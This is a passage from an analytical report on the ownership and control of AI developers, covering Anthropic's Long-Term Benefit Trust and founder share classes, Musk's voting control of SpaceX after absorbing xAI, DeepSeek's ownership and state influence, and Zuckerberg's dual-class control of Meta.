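The founders hold more than 50.1 per cent of the general vote, because they also vote their own Class A shares. If Amazon's and Google's stock is all Class N, then Class N makes up at least a third of the equity, and the founders own about 14 per cent of Class A. Those shares would give them around 7 per cent of the general vote on top of Class F, or about 57 per cent in all.

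Their gifts will reduce this extra part, though giving away shares does not always mean giving away the votes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 33 exhibits to the October filing include two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities. These votes make no difference while most of the founders agree, but they would matter if the Class F share lapsed.

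The last column of the table overstates the danger for two reasons. Even after giving away 80 per cent, each co-founder would have shares worth about 4 billion dollars at the offer price, and a founder who cares about the charities that receive the rest will still mind if those shares fall in value. More importantly, the condition was meant for a controller who can make decisions alone. Anthropic's founders can win any general vote but elect only three of the seven directors, and the board approves large investments, acquisitions and the chief executive's pay.

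### Electing directors and voting on proposals

Ordinary shareholders have no vote on the four trust seats. The trustees use their single share to elect and remove those directors. Zinner notes that, under the final prospectus, the trust's choice for one of the four seats also needs a further approval. If the trust could not get that approval and the seat stayed empty, its directors would make up three of six, as they did in early October, rather than a majority.

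Founder LLC decides the other three seats because it holds 50.1 per cent of the vote. If investors nominated their own candidate and every Class A holder except the founders supported that candidate, the candidate would still lose with less than 49.9 per cent. Anthropic warned buyers in its filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

Before the listing, investors with preferred stock elected one director of their own. Shareholders now fill all three seats outside the trust's control in the general vote. The listing left the trust's right to four seats intact but shifted power from the investors to the founders.

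A shareholder proposal goes to the same vote. A pension fund might ask Anthropic to publish more about safety incidents. Founder LLC votes as a majority of the seven co-founders wish, so four of them can defeat the proposal even if every other shareholder supports it. Those four together own about 5 per cent of the company, and would own about 1 per cent after their gifts.

If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as Class A. For example, if three founders favour the pension fund's proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, and Class A holders vote 70 to 30 in favour, Class F does the same and the proposal passes with 70 per cent. Seven founders who all vote yes or no cannot tie, so public shareholders will decide such a question only if a founder abstains or has left. If six founders remain and split three to three, the side that expects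 public shareholders' support has no reason to compromise.

### Ending or overriding the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majorities would rise as the trust gained board seats. Anthropic called this a failsafe for an experiment that might go wrong, but it did not give the percentages, so outsiders could not tell whether a few large investors could make such changes or whether the founders held enough shares to stop them.

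Three years later, loops looked for this power in Anthropic's charter and did not find it. The charter allowed Class T to be converted into ordinary shares, but only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. So loops concluded that any way of removing the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret, and presumed that some large majority of shareholders could dissolve the trust.

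The trust agreement also allowed the company, and groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough, to enforce the trust. This reads most naturally as a right to go to court if the trustees broke the agreement's terms. Some observers suspected that it gave investors a second way to get rid of the trust, which would be a much broader power. Even on the narrower reading, the provision leaves enforcement to the parties the trust is supposed to keep in balance, whereas at OpenAI two state attorneys general have enforcement power.

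The listing gave the founders and employees some control. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This explains why Anthropic created Class E, a stock that pays nothing and has no vote on ordinary business. According to Popular AI, its holders vote on specified protections. Rijo reports that employees lose the stock if they join a competitor.

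A crisis like OpenAI's in November 2023 would show how much this weakens the trust. If the trust's four directors lost confidence in Dario Amodei and outvoted the other three to dismiss him, the founders could not remove those four by a general vote. But if the founders and staff wanted him back, they could try to overrule the trust itself. OpenAI's employees had no vote, so they had to threaten to leave for Microsoft. Anthropic's employees could vote instead of threatening to leave, and the company would survive.

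A lawful procedure is better for the company than a threat of mass resignation, and it lets the trustees argue their case before people vote. It is also harder to resist, because the vote would bind the trustees, whereas OpenAI's directors in 2023 could doubt that the staff would carry out their threat. The voters would also be judging a dispute between the trust and the executives they work for.

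The trust could still win. Some founders might side with it, and so might employees who joined because of the company's safety record if the trustees had good evidence. The override is least likely to succeed when the chief executive has lost the confidence of both colleagues and directors, which is when the trust has most reason to act. Trustees are most likely to be overridden when they are right about a danger that the people building the technology do not see. This may be a smaller weakness at Anthropic than elsewhere because its staff have worried more about such dangers than most of the industry, but staff change and the company is growing fast.

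### If the founders leave or Class T disappears

The Class F share has no fixed expiry date. It lapses once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven co-founders as members for 90 days. Like most of the sunset clauses that Kim and Michaely studied, this one depends on an event that the controllers can largely avoid. Most of the founders would have to leave first, and as they left, control of the general vote would pass to fewer people. Three members would be a majority of five, and once only three remained, two would be enough, who could be the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei.

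Who elects the board then depends on which special shares still exist.

| Special shares in force | Who elects the trust's four seats | Who elects the other three seats |
|---|---|---|
| Class T and Class F | The trust | Founder LLC |
| Class T only | The trust | Class A holders |
| Class F only | Founder LLC | Founder LLC |
| Neither | Class A holders | Class A holders |

Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic while Class F lasts, and the trust to run it once enough of them have gone. The 2023 design was meant to produce the arrangement in the second row, but the founders' votes postpone it, perhaps for decades.

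The third row follows from the terms of Class F, which carries a vote on every director the trust does not elect. If Class T disappeared and the charter made no other provision, Founder LLC would choose the whole board. The founders therefore stand to gain the most from ending the trust, and they are one of the two groups whose votes can end it. They may never want to, but the employees are the only check on them in that vote. The arrangement would have been safer if the founders gained nothing from the trust's removal.

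Anthropic has made some provision for these cases. After Class F lapses, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, so that in any one year shareholders can replace only about a third of the directors they elect. KSL notes that companies once used such staggered boards to stop hostile takeovers, and that large American companies have mostly abandoned them in this century. As long as the trust elects four directors, a hostile buyer could not win a majority of the board anyway. The staggered terms matter most in the last row of the table, where they would be the only obstacle to a buyer taking control of the board, and would only delay it.

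The filing also covers the possibility that someone with no commitment to the mission acquires Class T. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. That is a much weaker safeguard than a trust that picks directors for their commitment to the purpose, because a PBC's directors have wide discretion in balancing profit against that purpose. Anthropic says it planned for such exits in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

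### How independent the trustees are

The trust has places for five trustees, and four people were serving when Anthropic filed its final prospectus:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the economist and former chair of the US Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on national security

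When it announced Bernanke's appointment in July, Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of its management and investors, and stressed that they own no Anthropic equity. This answers one of the objections to OpenAI's arrangement, because the trustees would lose no money if directors elected by the trust delayed a model and the shares fell. The trustees are also a separate body from Anthropic's board, whereas most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI's board.

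However, separation makes it harder for the trustees to stay informed. The directors who dismissed Altman complained that he kept them uninformed, even though they attended board meetings. Anthropic's trustees are further removed from the company. They need to know a good deal about it to judge whether the directors they elect are doing their job, but they depend for that information on those same directors, the company's executives and the notices they receive.

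The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, as Zinner describes. They serve one-year terms, with no limit on the number of terms. Three trustees are a majority whether or not the fifth seat is filled, so three people can decide who will choose most of the board of a company worth about 1.5 trillion dollars. Means's comparison with the College of Cardinals suits the trust better than it suited railroad managers, since the trustees at least have no business of their own to protect. Because terms are short, the other trustees can quickly drop someone who neglects the work or someone who dissents.

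Investors have no part in these appointments, but management learns of them early. The trustees must tell the board's Nominating and Governance Committee in advance who will join the body meant to oversee the company, and co-founder Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules would normally keep an executive off it. Anthropic is exempt because it counts as a controlled company, a status that KSL attributes to the trust's power to elect most of the board. Amodei's seat gives her no veto, but advance notice gives management time to object privately, and trustees who want to stay on good terms with the company may listen.

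For the trust's first three years, its critics complained most about secrecy. In October 2026, before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque and said it could block important decisions under rules nobody outside had seen. That month, also before the filing, loops asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that might have bound the trust's choice of directors. The trust agreement, founders' agreement, charter and bylaws became public as exhibits on 26 October. Rijo lists a stockholders' agreement among the other exhibits, but no voting agreement.

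Publishing the rules answers the complaint about them but does not show how the trustees apply them. Anthropic (2026) has begun publishing a yearly *Public Benefit Report* on its progress towards the charter's purpose, and the report ends with a commentary from the trust. It would be more useful to know which candidates the trustees rejected, what advice the company refused, and why a seat that decided their majority stayed empty from May until at least October. The public record on this point is somewhat better for OpenAI's safety committee, but only because Kolter had to testify in a lawsuit.

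Mowshowitz has a different complaint, that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The list of trustees supports him. Anthropic describes the trust as combining expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The present members cover the last three well, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, was known mainly for that work, but he left in 2024 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The board committee on safety and risk has the same gap, since its members in October were Narasimhan, a drug company executive, and Liddell, a former government official.

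Expertise in AI may matter less for trustees than for directors, because trustees mainly pick good directors and remove bad ones. Few people have more experience than Bernanke of running an institution that has to resist pressure from markets and politicians. But a trustee who cannot judge a technical dispute has to rely on someone else's account of it, and the most knowledgeable people available work for Anthropic. The trustees also have a vacancy to fill among themselves, and no shareholder, founder or employee has a vote on whom they choose.

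## xAI and DeepSeek: companies led by one dominant owner

Neither Elon Musk at xAI nor Liang Wenfeng at DeepSeek answers to a trust or a foundation. xAI, which develops the Grok models, now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. Musk owns a little under half of SpaceX's shares and has more than four-fifths of the votes. Liang founded DeepSeek, a private Chinese developer, and largely owned it according to 2024 figures.

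### How xAI became part of SpaceX

Musk started xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* quotes its purpose, which was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". An outsider had to assess its progress each year, and xAI had to publish a report. xAI gave up this status without publicity in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* recounts that CNBC later found the change in Nevada's records. OpenAI needed two attorneys general not to object before it could restructure, but xAI had no known mission guardian that could block the change.

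In March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, with its own shares. The deal valued X at $33 billion, according to TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026). SpaceX committed $2 billion to xAI that July, probably for less than 5 per cent of it, and bought the whole company in February 2026. In June SpaceX sold shares to the public at $135 each and listed on Nasdaq. People who had invested in xAI in 2024 therefore owned part of a social network by 2025 and part of a rocket company by 2026. Musk controlled the companies on both sides of each merger, and SpaceX accounts for the mergers as deals between entities under common control.

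### Musk's shares and votes

SpaceX has ordinary dual-class stock. Class A shares have one vote each, Class B shares have ten, and the two classes vote together on most matters. The one important addition is that Class B holders alone elect 51 per cent of the directors, rounded up, which is currently five of eight. Musk owns about 92 per cent of Class B, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

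That filing gives two figures for Musk's share of the votes after the listing. The higher, 84.4 per cent, includes 350 million shares that he could acquire by exercising options. Without them he has 82.4 per cent, or 82.3 per cent if the banks selling the shares use their right to buy more. The banks had used that right in full by the time SpaceX closed the offering.

His economic stake follows from the share counts. Leaving out the options, he had about 849 million Class A and 5,219 million Class B shares, out of 13,159 million in all:

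(849 + 5,219) ÷ 13,159 ≈ 46%

About 1,302 million of Musk's Class B shares are still subject to performance and other conditions, although he can already vote them. Without those shares, his stake is about 40 per cent. Davis (2026), in *All in the Family*, gets 48 per cent by counting both the conditional shares and the options. If his stake is taken as 46 per cent, the wedge is 36 percentage points and he bears nearly half of any fall in SpaceX's value. Under the private-benefit condition, he therefore has much more reason to avoid waste than Anthropic's founders, who own less than a tenth of their company.

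Someone with 46 per cent of an ordinary company would also win almost every shareholder vote. The special shares matter more because they would let Musk keep choosing most of the board after selling most of his stake. To choose five of the eight directors, he needs only more than half of the Class B shares. Other people hold about 477 million of these, so he could keep slightly more than that number, about 3.6 per cent of the company, and sell the rest. He would lose his majority in the combined vote, but that vote fills only three seats. If the other Class B holders sold first, he would need even fewer shares, because Class B shares generally turn into Class A when their owners sell them.

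The right to elect most of the board lasts as long as any Class B share exists. SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities, and existing ones keep their ten votes if they pass to relatives or to some kinds of trust. Musk's heirs could therefore inherit control.

Musk also loses little voting power when SpaceX pays for acquisitions in shares. SpaceX agreed to buy the developer of the coding assistant Cursor for about $60 billion in stock, according to Law360's *SpaceX Inks $60B Cursor Deal As Gibson Dunn, Kirkland Lead*. If SpaceX paid in Class A shares at the June offer price, Musk's economic stake would fall by about one and a half percentage points, and his share of the votes by only half a point.

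### What outside shareholders can do

Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. Only a majority of Class B votes can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, so he cannot lose these posts without his consent. The law professor Lucian Bebchuk called this rule "not common" in the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, because boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive. SpaceX's directors lack this power, which OpenAI's directors used in 2023 to dismiss their chief executive, though they could not make the decision last.

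Class A holders have other rights, but most of them lead back to Musk or require a great deal of money.

| What a Class A holder might try | What the rules require | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elect a director | A majority of Class B for five seats, and of all votes for three | Musk decides all eight |
| Put a proposal to a vote | Shares worth $1 million, or 3% of the voting shares, held for six months, and an appeal to holders of at least 67% of the votes | Musk can defeat any proposal |
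| Sue directors on the company's behalf | 3% of all shares, alone or as a group | A stake worth about $53 billion at the offer price |
| Sue over the holder's own losses | Texas's Business Court or, failing that, private arbitration, with no jury | No class action unless SpaceX agrees |

All shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18 per cent of the votes. A shareholder who wants to make a proposal therefore cannot meet the 67 per cent requirement without soliciting Musk's support, even if the proposal is aimed at him.

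The threshold for suing on the company's behalf is almost as restrictive. It is 3 per cent of all shares, which is more than 5 per cent of Class A. The only holder besides Musk that the prospectus lists above that level is Valor, the investment firm of SpaceX director Antonio Gracias. Valor leases computing equipment to an xAI subsidiary under three contracts that provide for about $20.2 billion in payments. So as of May 2026, the outside investor best placed to sue SpaceX's directors was the firm of one of them, and it had large contracts to protect. Other investors would have to act together to reach the threshold.

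Gracias also sits on the committee that oversees executive pay and nominates directors. The board does not class him as independent, but SpaceX is allowed to put him on the committee because it is a controlled company. The board classes five of its eight directors as independent. One of them, Ira Ehrenpreis, is also a director of Tesla, the carmaker Musk runs, and another, Donald Harrison, is an executive at Google, which owns SpaceX stock and competes with xAI. Such ties do not prove that a director will defer to Musk, but a director who does not would have little leverage, because Musk can replace any of them.

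SpaceX is a Texas company, and Texas law matters most when a director has a conflict of interest. Delaware courts have traditionally been able to make a director who is on both sides of a deal prove that the price and the process were fair. In a listed Texas company, a conflict of interest alone does not put that burden on the director. The shareholder must overcome the presumption that the director acted properly, and then prove a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. A shareholder who can show only that a deal was careless or one-sided might therefore lose.

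The limits on where and how shareholders can sue may not survive in court. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*, written by lawyers, calls the arrangement untested and expects challenges. It also says the arrangement could backfire, because thousands of investors who cannot join a class action might each start an arbitration. To address this, when more than three claims arise from the same conduct, SpaceX's bylaws put the later ones on hold until arbitrators have decided the first.

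Large investors objected before the listing. The Texas Lawbook describes a letter of 13 May from the comptrollers of New York State and New York City and California's public pension fund, which criticised terms including the permanent extra votes, the protection of Musk's positions in the company and the barriers to lawsuits. In June the Council of Institutional Investors told SpaceX that Class A buyers would have "little or no voice" even as their economic stake grew (CII, 2026). The offering still raised at least $75 billion. Davis expected the market to accept the terms because of Musk's record, and also expected strong demand from index funds, which buy regardless of price. The sale is therefore weak evidence that investors thought the terms were good, though the prospectus did disclose them.

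### Both sides of the xAI merger

SpaceX's purchase of xAI was a practical test of Musk's conflict of interest. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cites people familiar with the deal who said it valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. SpaceX had a strong business in rockets and satellite internet. xAI had billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of which came from Musk's other companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026).

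Under SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. The agreement used a price of $526.59 for a SpaceX share, before a later five-for-one split, which gives

0.1433 × $526.59 ≈ $75.46

for each xAI share. xAI had about 3.2 billion shares, and roughly 3.3 billion with options and other promised stock, so the ratio agrees with the reported $250 billion.

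xAI's owners received about a fifth of the combined company. Suppose xAI was really worth only $125 billion and SpaceX was worth its full trillion. The combined company would then be worth $1,125 billion, and xAI's owners would have received a fifth of that, $225 billion, in return for a business worth $125 billion. SpaceX's earlier owners would have lost the other $100 billion.

A controller's gain from such a mistake depends on the difference between their stakes in the two companies. Someone who owned half of both would lose as much on one as they gained on the other. With hypothetical stakes of 50 per cent in xAI and 40 per cent in SpaceX, they would gain $50 billion on xAI and lose $40 billion on SpaceX. A controller may also want the deal for reasons unrelated to the ratio, such as rescuing a struggling company without giving it up to a lender or a rival.

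Some investors were in a similar position to this hypothetical controller. Davis lists Fidelity and Andreessen Horowitz as minority shareholders of both companies, so they had less reason to care about the ratio than Google, which he lists only as a shareholder of SpaceX.

There was stronger outside evidence for xAI's price than for SpaceX's. By Davis's figures, investors had put $20 billion into xAI in January 2026 at a valuation of $250 billion, including the new money. The last SpaceX fundraising in his table, from September 2025, valued the company at $400 billion, and the merger valued it at two and a half times that. Since the exchange ratio depended on both prices, SpaceX's other shareholders would have lost if SpaceX was priced too low or xAI too high.

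The formal review gave little protection against either mistake. xAI's "sole director" approved the merger. The agreement does not name the director, but it was evidently Musk, because the prospectus lists him as a member of xAI's board until the acquisition. He also signed for xAI as its president. SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, signed for SpaceX, and Musk was primarily responsible for decisions about Johnsen's pay. SpaceX's directors approved the deal unanimously, and the agreement's account of the approvals mentions no committee of independent directors.

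The merger required a majority of shareholder votes at both companies and a separate majority vote of xAI's preferred stockholders. But the agreement did not require the consent of shareholders independent of Musk. The parties signed on Saturday 31 January and closed the following Monday, as planned. xAI shareholders who had not consented could demand the fair value of their shares in cash under Nevada law. The agreement gave SpaceX's shareholders no comparable right.

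A poor process does not prove that the price was unfair. Davis recalls that Tesla bought SolarCity, another company with close ties to Musk, in 2016, and that a Delaware court applied its strictest test to the deal and ruled for Musk in 2022. The judge could examine who proposed and negotiated the deal and what the directors knew. The public cannot answer those questions about xAI. The June listing helps little because it valued the combined company at about $1.8 trillion without showing how much of that came from xAI.

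A merger between SpaceX and Tesla would face more scrutiny. In October 2026 Musk called the idea a good one, and each company formed a special committee of its board, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. They had not agreed on terms by early December. EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026) reports that a deal would need the support of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares. Musk owned only about a fifth of Tesla in late 2025, so its other shareholders could block a deal, which SpaceX's could not do on their own. Davis estimates that an equal merger would leave Musk with about 55 per cent of the combined votes. Even if he fell below half, he could still choose most directors as long as SpaceX was the surviving company and its Class B rights stayed in place.

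### DeepSeek and the Chinese state

DeepSeek has published nothing like SpaceX's prospectus, and there is much less evidence about its ownership. Liang founded it in Hangzhou in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded that trades using computer models. Journalists often call High-Flyer the owner of DeepSeek, but Chinese press accounts of company records from 2024 attributed about 84 per cent of DeepSeek to Liang himself, through intermediate entities. The difference affects who would receive the profits more than who is in charge, because Liang is the dominant figure at both companies.

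The 84 per cent figure is for 2024 only, so it cannot show whether outsiders invested in 2026 or on what terms. Liang told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money soon and that its difficulty was getting advanced chips rather than cash. Even a small investor could change who controls the company if its contract included a veto or a board seat, and such contracts are usually private.

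Liang's stake is so large that he would bear most of the losses from his own mistakes and have few other shareholders to exploit. The more important limit on his control is the state, which can influence a private Chinese company without owning any of it.

One channel is the Communist Party, whose constitution calls for a party organisation wherever at least three full members work. China's Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for the organisation's activities. These organisations have a leading role in major decisions at state-owned companies. Their formal task in private companies is to promote party policy and see that the company obeys the law, but their actual influence varies. A company of DeepSeek's size probably employs enough members to need one, but there is little public evidence about what such an organisation does there.

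The state can also buy a special share, often about 1 per cent of an important subsidiary, that comes with a board seat or a say over content. In 2021, a state-backed investor acquired 1 per cent of a main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and with it one of the subsidiary's three board seats. This is control through a legal device, and the size of the stake indicates almost nothing about the power attached to it. The 2024 accounts of DeepSeek's owners mention no such share.

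Regulation gives Chinese officials more direct influence, because they can block a product without having a vote on the board. Under rules that took effect in 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must uphold "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

News reports also describe informal instructions. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees faced limits on foreign travel and that provincial officials were screening potential investors. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of chips from the American company Nvidia. According to that report, the attempt ran into technical trouble, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training. Both accounts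 relied on unnamed people, and neither shows officials running the company. If the Financial Times account is right, officials could get DeepSeek to try something expensive, but Liang's engineers kept some freedom to change course when it failed.

### Special votes and majority ownership

Musk and Liang hold similar power over the choice of directors, but they get it in different ways.

| | Musk at SpaceX | Liang at DeepSeek |
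|---|---|---|
| Share of profits | About 46%, or 40% without conditional shares | About 84% in 2024 |
| Share of votes | 82.3% after the listing | Probably close to his ownership, but the terms are private |
| Kind of control in Means's scale | Legal device | Almost complete ownership |
| Owner's part of a $1 billion loss | About $460 million | About $840 million |
| What outsiders can learn | Detailed public filings | Company records and press reports |

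Shares with extra votes are most useful to an owner who needs other people's money. Davis compares the $75 billion from SpaceX's listing to three years of its capital spending and expects the company to seek far more from investors. Musk can keep selling Class A stock, and SpaceX's charter also allows for ten billion nonvoting shares. Liang could pay for DeepSeek from his own fund only while he could afford its costs. If he sold ordinary shares to buy much more computing power, he would give up votes in proportion, unless he negotiated a special class of shares for himself.

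Governments also have power over Musk. SpaceX warns investors that the United States can end its contracts at will, bar it from new ones and withdraw security clearances. Because SpaceX launches military satellites, it cannot easily ignore the government's wishes. But these powers are set out in published law and contracts, and SpaceX can contest their use in court. Liang would find it much harder to refuse an official's private request, or even to prove that he had received one.

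## Meta and Google: founders' votes in listed companies

Musk owns close to half of SpaceX. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, a listed company, with a much smaller stake. He is its founder, chairman and chief executive. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and develops the Muse AI models. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also have most of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, but they leave daily management to others.

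### Zuckerberg's votes and economic stake

Meta's Class A shares have one vote each and its Class B shares have ten. Meta's *Schedule 14A Information* (2026), the proxy statement for its annual meeting in May, lists 2,196 million Class A shares and 342.4 million Class B shares. Zuckerberg held 341.8 million of the Class B shares. He could also vote about 0.6 million Class A shares belonging to Biohub, a research organisation, but had no financial interest in them.

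Votes: (10 × 341.8 + 0.6) ÷ (10 × 342.4 + 2,196) ≈ 60.8%

Profits: 341.8 ÷ (342.4 + 2,196) ≈ 13.5%

The wedge between Zuckerberg's share of the votes and his share of the equity is therefore 47 percentage points. The two classes of shares vote together on directors, so he can choose all twelve. With ten-vote shares, he needs only about 9.1 per cent of the equity for a majority of the votes, and could sell almost a third of his stake without losing control.

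### How the other shareholders vote

Shareholders have repeatedly asked Meta to give every share one vote. The 2026 proposal, reproduced in *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* from the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), suggested phasing out the extra votes within seven years or another period that the board could justify. Meta's board opposed it, arguing that the present structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term.

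According to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), there were 1,312,681,056 votes for the proposal and 3,647,675,248 against:

1,312,681,056 ÷ (1,312,681,056 + 3,647,675,248) ≈ 26.5%

Meta does not publish results by share class, but anyone can estimate how the other shareholders voted. corpgov, in *Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter post, assumes that Zuckerberg cast all his 3,418,879,127 votes against the proposal and subtracts them:

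3,647,675,248 − 3,418,879,127 = 228,796,121 votes against

1,312,681,056 ÷ (1,312,681,056 + 228,796,121) ≈ 85.2%

The assumption is safe. Everyone else cast only about 1.55 billion votes on the proposal, so most of the 3.6 billion votes against it must have been his. The 85 per cent counts only shareholders who voted. All the shares outside his control carried about 2.2 billion votes, and the proposal had the support of about 60 per cent of those votes even if shareholders who did not vote are counted as opposed.

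The same subtraction works for the other questions at the meeting. For the election of directors, corpgov takes Zuckerberg's votes from the "for" side.

| Question in May 2026 | Support among all votes | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| A vote on executive pay every year | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| Voting results by share class | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| A report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% |
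| A data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Electing Zuckerberg as a director | 93.6% | 79.4% |
| Electing John Elkann as a director | 82.7% | 44.6% |

Most outside shareholders wanted Zuckerberg on the board, but without a guaranteed majority of the votes. They would have rejected only one director, Elkann, who had missed more than a quarter of his meetings in 2025. They would also have rejected both proposals about AI. Equal voting would let them remove Zuckerberg, but these results give little reason to think they would have used it in 2026 to change how Meta develops AI.

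### Meta's AI spending since 2025

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. At the end of that month, Zuckerberg told staff in a memo that he was combining Meta's AI teams into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Wang. Zuckerberg recruited researchers personally, and newspapers reported pay offers worth more than $100 million. By the end of the year Meta had reorganised the division again and cut about 600 jobs from it. Yann LeCun, Meta's best-known AI scientist, was also leaving to start a company.

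None of this needed a shareholder vote. In Meta's proxy statement, the lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, wrote that the board had actively overseen the AI strategy, including spending on talent and infrastructure. Formally, this is the separation Fama and Jensen recommended, in which managers propose decisions and directors approve them. But Mark Zuckerberg both makes the proposals and chooses the directors, and there is no public sign that they refused him anything important.

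The share price was investors' main way to respond, and Meta raised its spending plans after both a fall and a rise. On 29 October 2025 Meta said that its capital spending, about 70 billion dollars that year, would grow by notably more in 2026. The shares fell about 11 per cent the next day, which cost Zuckerberg nearly 30 billion dollars on paper. In January 2026 Meta announced a range of 115 to 135 billion dollars for the year, and the shares rose about 10 per cent because its advertising business was growing fast. By October the range was 135 to 145 billion, according to *Meta Creates New Stock Class to Fund AI Spending Spree* (Holloway, 2026).

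Zuckerberg has yielded to investor pressure before. In October 2022, when he was spending heavily on virtual reality, Meta's shares fell by almost a quarter in one day, after already dropping for a year. Within two weeks he announced 11,000 job cuts, and Meta later reduced its spending plans for 2023. He could have ignored the price then too. Perhaps the losses in 2025 were too small to move him, or he was more confident about AI. He owns 13.5 per cent of a company worth about 1.6 trillion dollars, so he has good reason to care about its value. His persistence is therefore better evidence that he believes in the plan than that he is indifferent to shareholders, though it does not show that the plan is right.

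### The share sale of October 2026

Meta had long paid for its investments out of advertising profits. On 26 October 2026 it announced plans to sell up to $95 billion of stock, which *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow* (Almazora, 2026) describes as the largest equity raise in the company's history. Meta immediately offered $22.5 billion of Class A shares and $12.5 billion of preferred shares that will later convert into common stock. The remaining roughly $60 billion was to come from new non-voting Class C shares (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*).

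Strong demand let Meta increase the Class A sale to $25 billion, or 40 million shares at $625 each. In *Meta 250亿美元股票发行获5倍超额认购*, a Chinese article citing Bloomberg, 杨 (Yang) reports that investors ordered about five times as many shares as were available, and that more than half of those sold went to long-term investors and existing shareholders. The offer price was 2.7 per cent below the last close before the announcement, and the shares ended the next day lower still, at $620.

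Meta does not receive the money for the Class A shares straight away. The banks' affiliates can borrow existing shares to sell, and Meta later delivers new ones in return for cash. EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026) puts the deadline at 19 November 2027 and the expected proceeds at about $24.9 billion. The new shares will carry less than 1 per cent of the votes. Large investors were evidently willing to finance Zuckerberg's plans with almost no say in them, although most shareholders had voted for equal voting rights five months earlier.

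### Non-voting shares and the lawsuits

Meta did not need Class C shares to raise $95 billion and let Zuckerberg keep his voting majority. He has about 3.4 billion votes and everyone else has 2.2 billion, so Meta could issue about 1.2 billion more Class A shares, worth about $760 billion at $625 each, before the other shareholders had as many votes as he does. In *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*, Gerut (2026) cites a similar figure of about $700 billion from Meta's filing. The limit could matter eventually, because Rijo (2026), in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*, expects the company to need far more than the October sale.

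Class C shares would affect Zuckerberg's finances more immediately. California was considering a wealth tax that could cost him billions of dollars, and he would lose votes if he sold Class B shares to pay it. Under the plan, every shareholder would receive one Class C share for each share they owned, so Zuckerberg could sell some of his Class C shares and keep all his votes.

Half of Meta's equity would then be non-voting, so the smallest stake that guarantees a majority of votes would fall from 9.1 to about 4.5 per cent. If Zuckerberg sold all his Class C shares and kept the rest, he would still have about 60 per cent of the votes but only 6.7 per cent of the profits. An agreement with Meta restricts how quickly he can sell and ties future Class C dividends to very high share-price targets. *Zuckerberg would be ‘paying to serve’ under wealth tax, Meta says* (Dina, 2026) reports that the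 agreement also requires him to stay for eight years. Meta justifies his one-dollar salary by saying that his large stake aligns his interests with other shareholders', but the plan would let him reduce that stake.

Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) shows how little approval the change required. A special committee of independent directors recommended it and the board agreed. On 20 October, seven companies belonging to Zuckerberg, which held 56.1 per cent of the votes, approved it by written consent. Meta held no meeting and told its other shareholders that they did not need to do anything.

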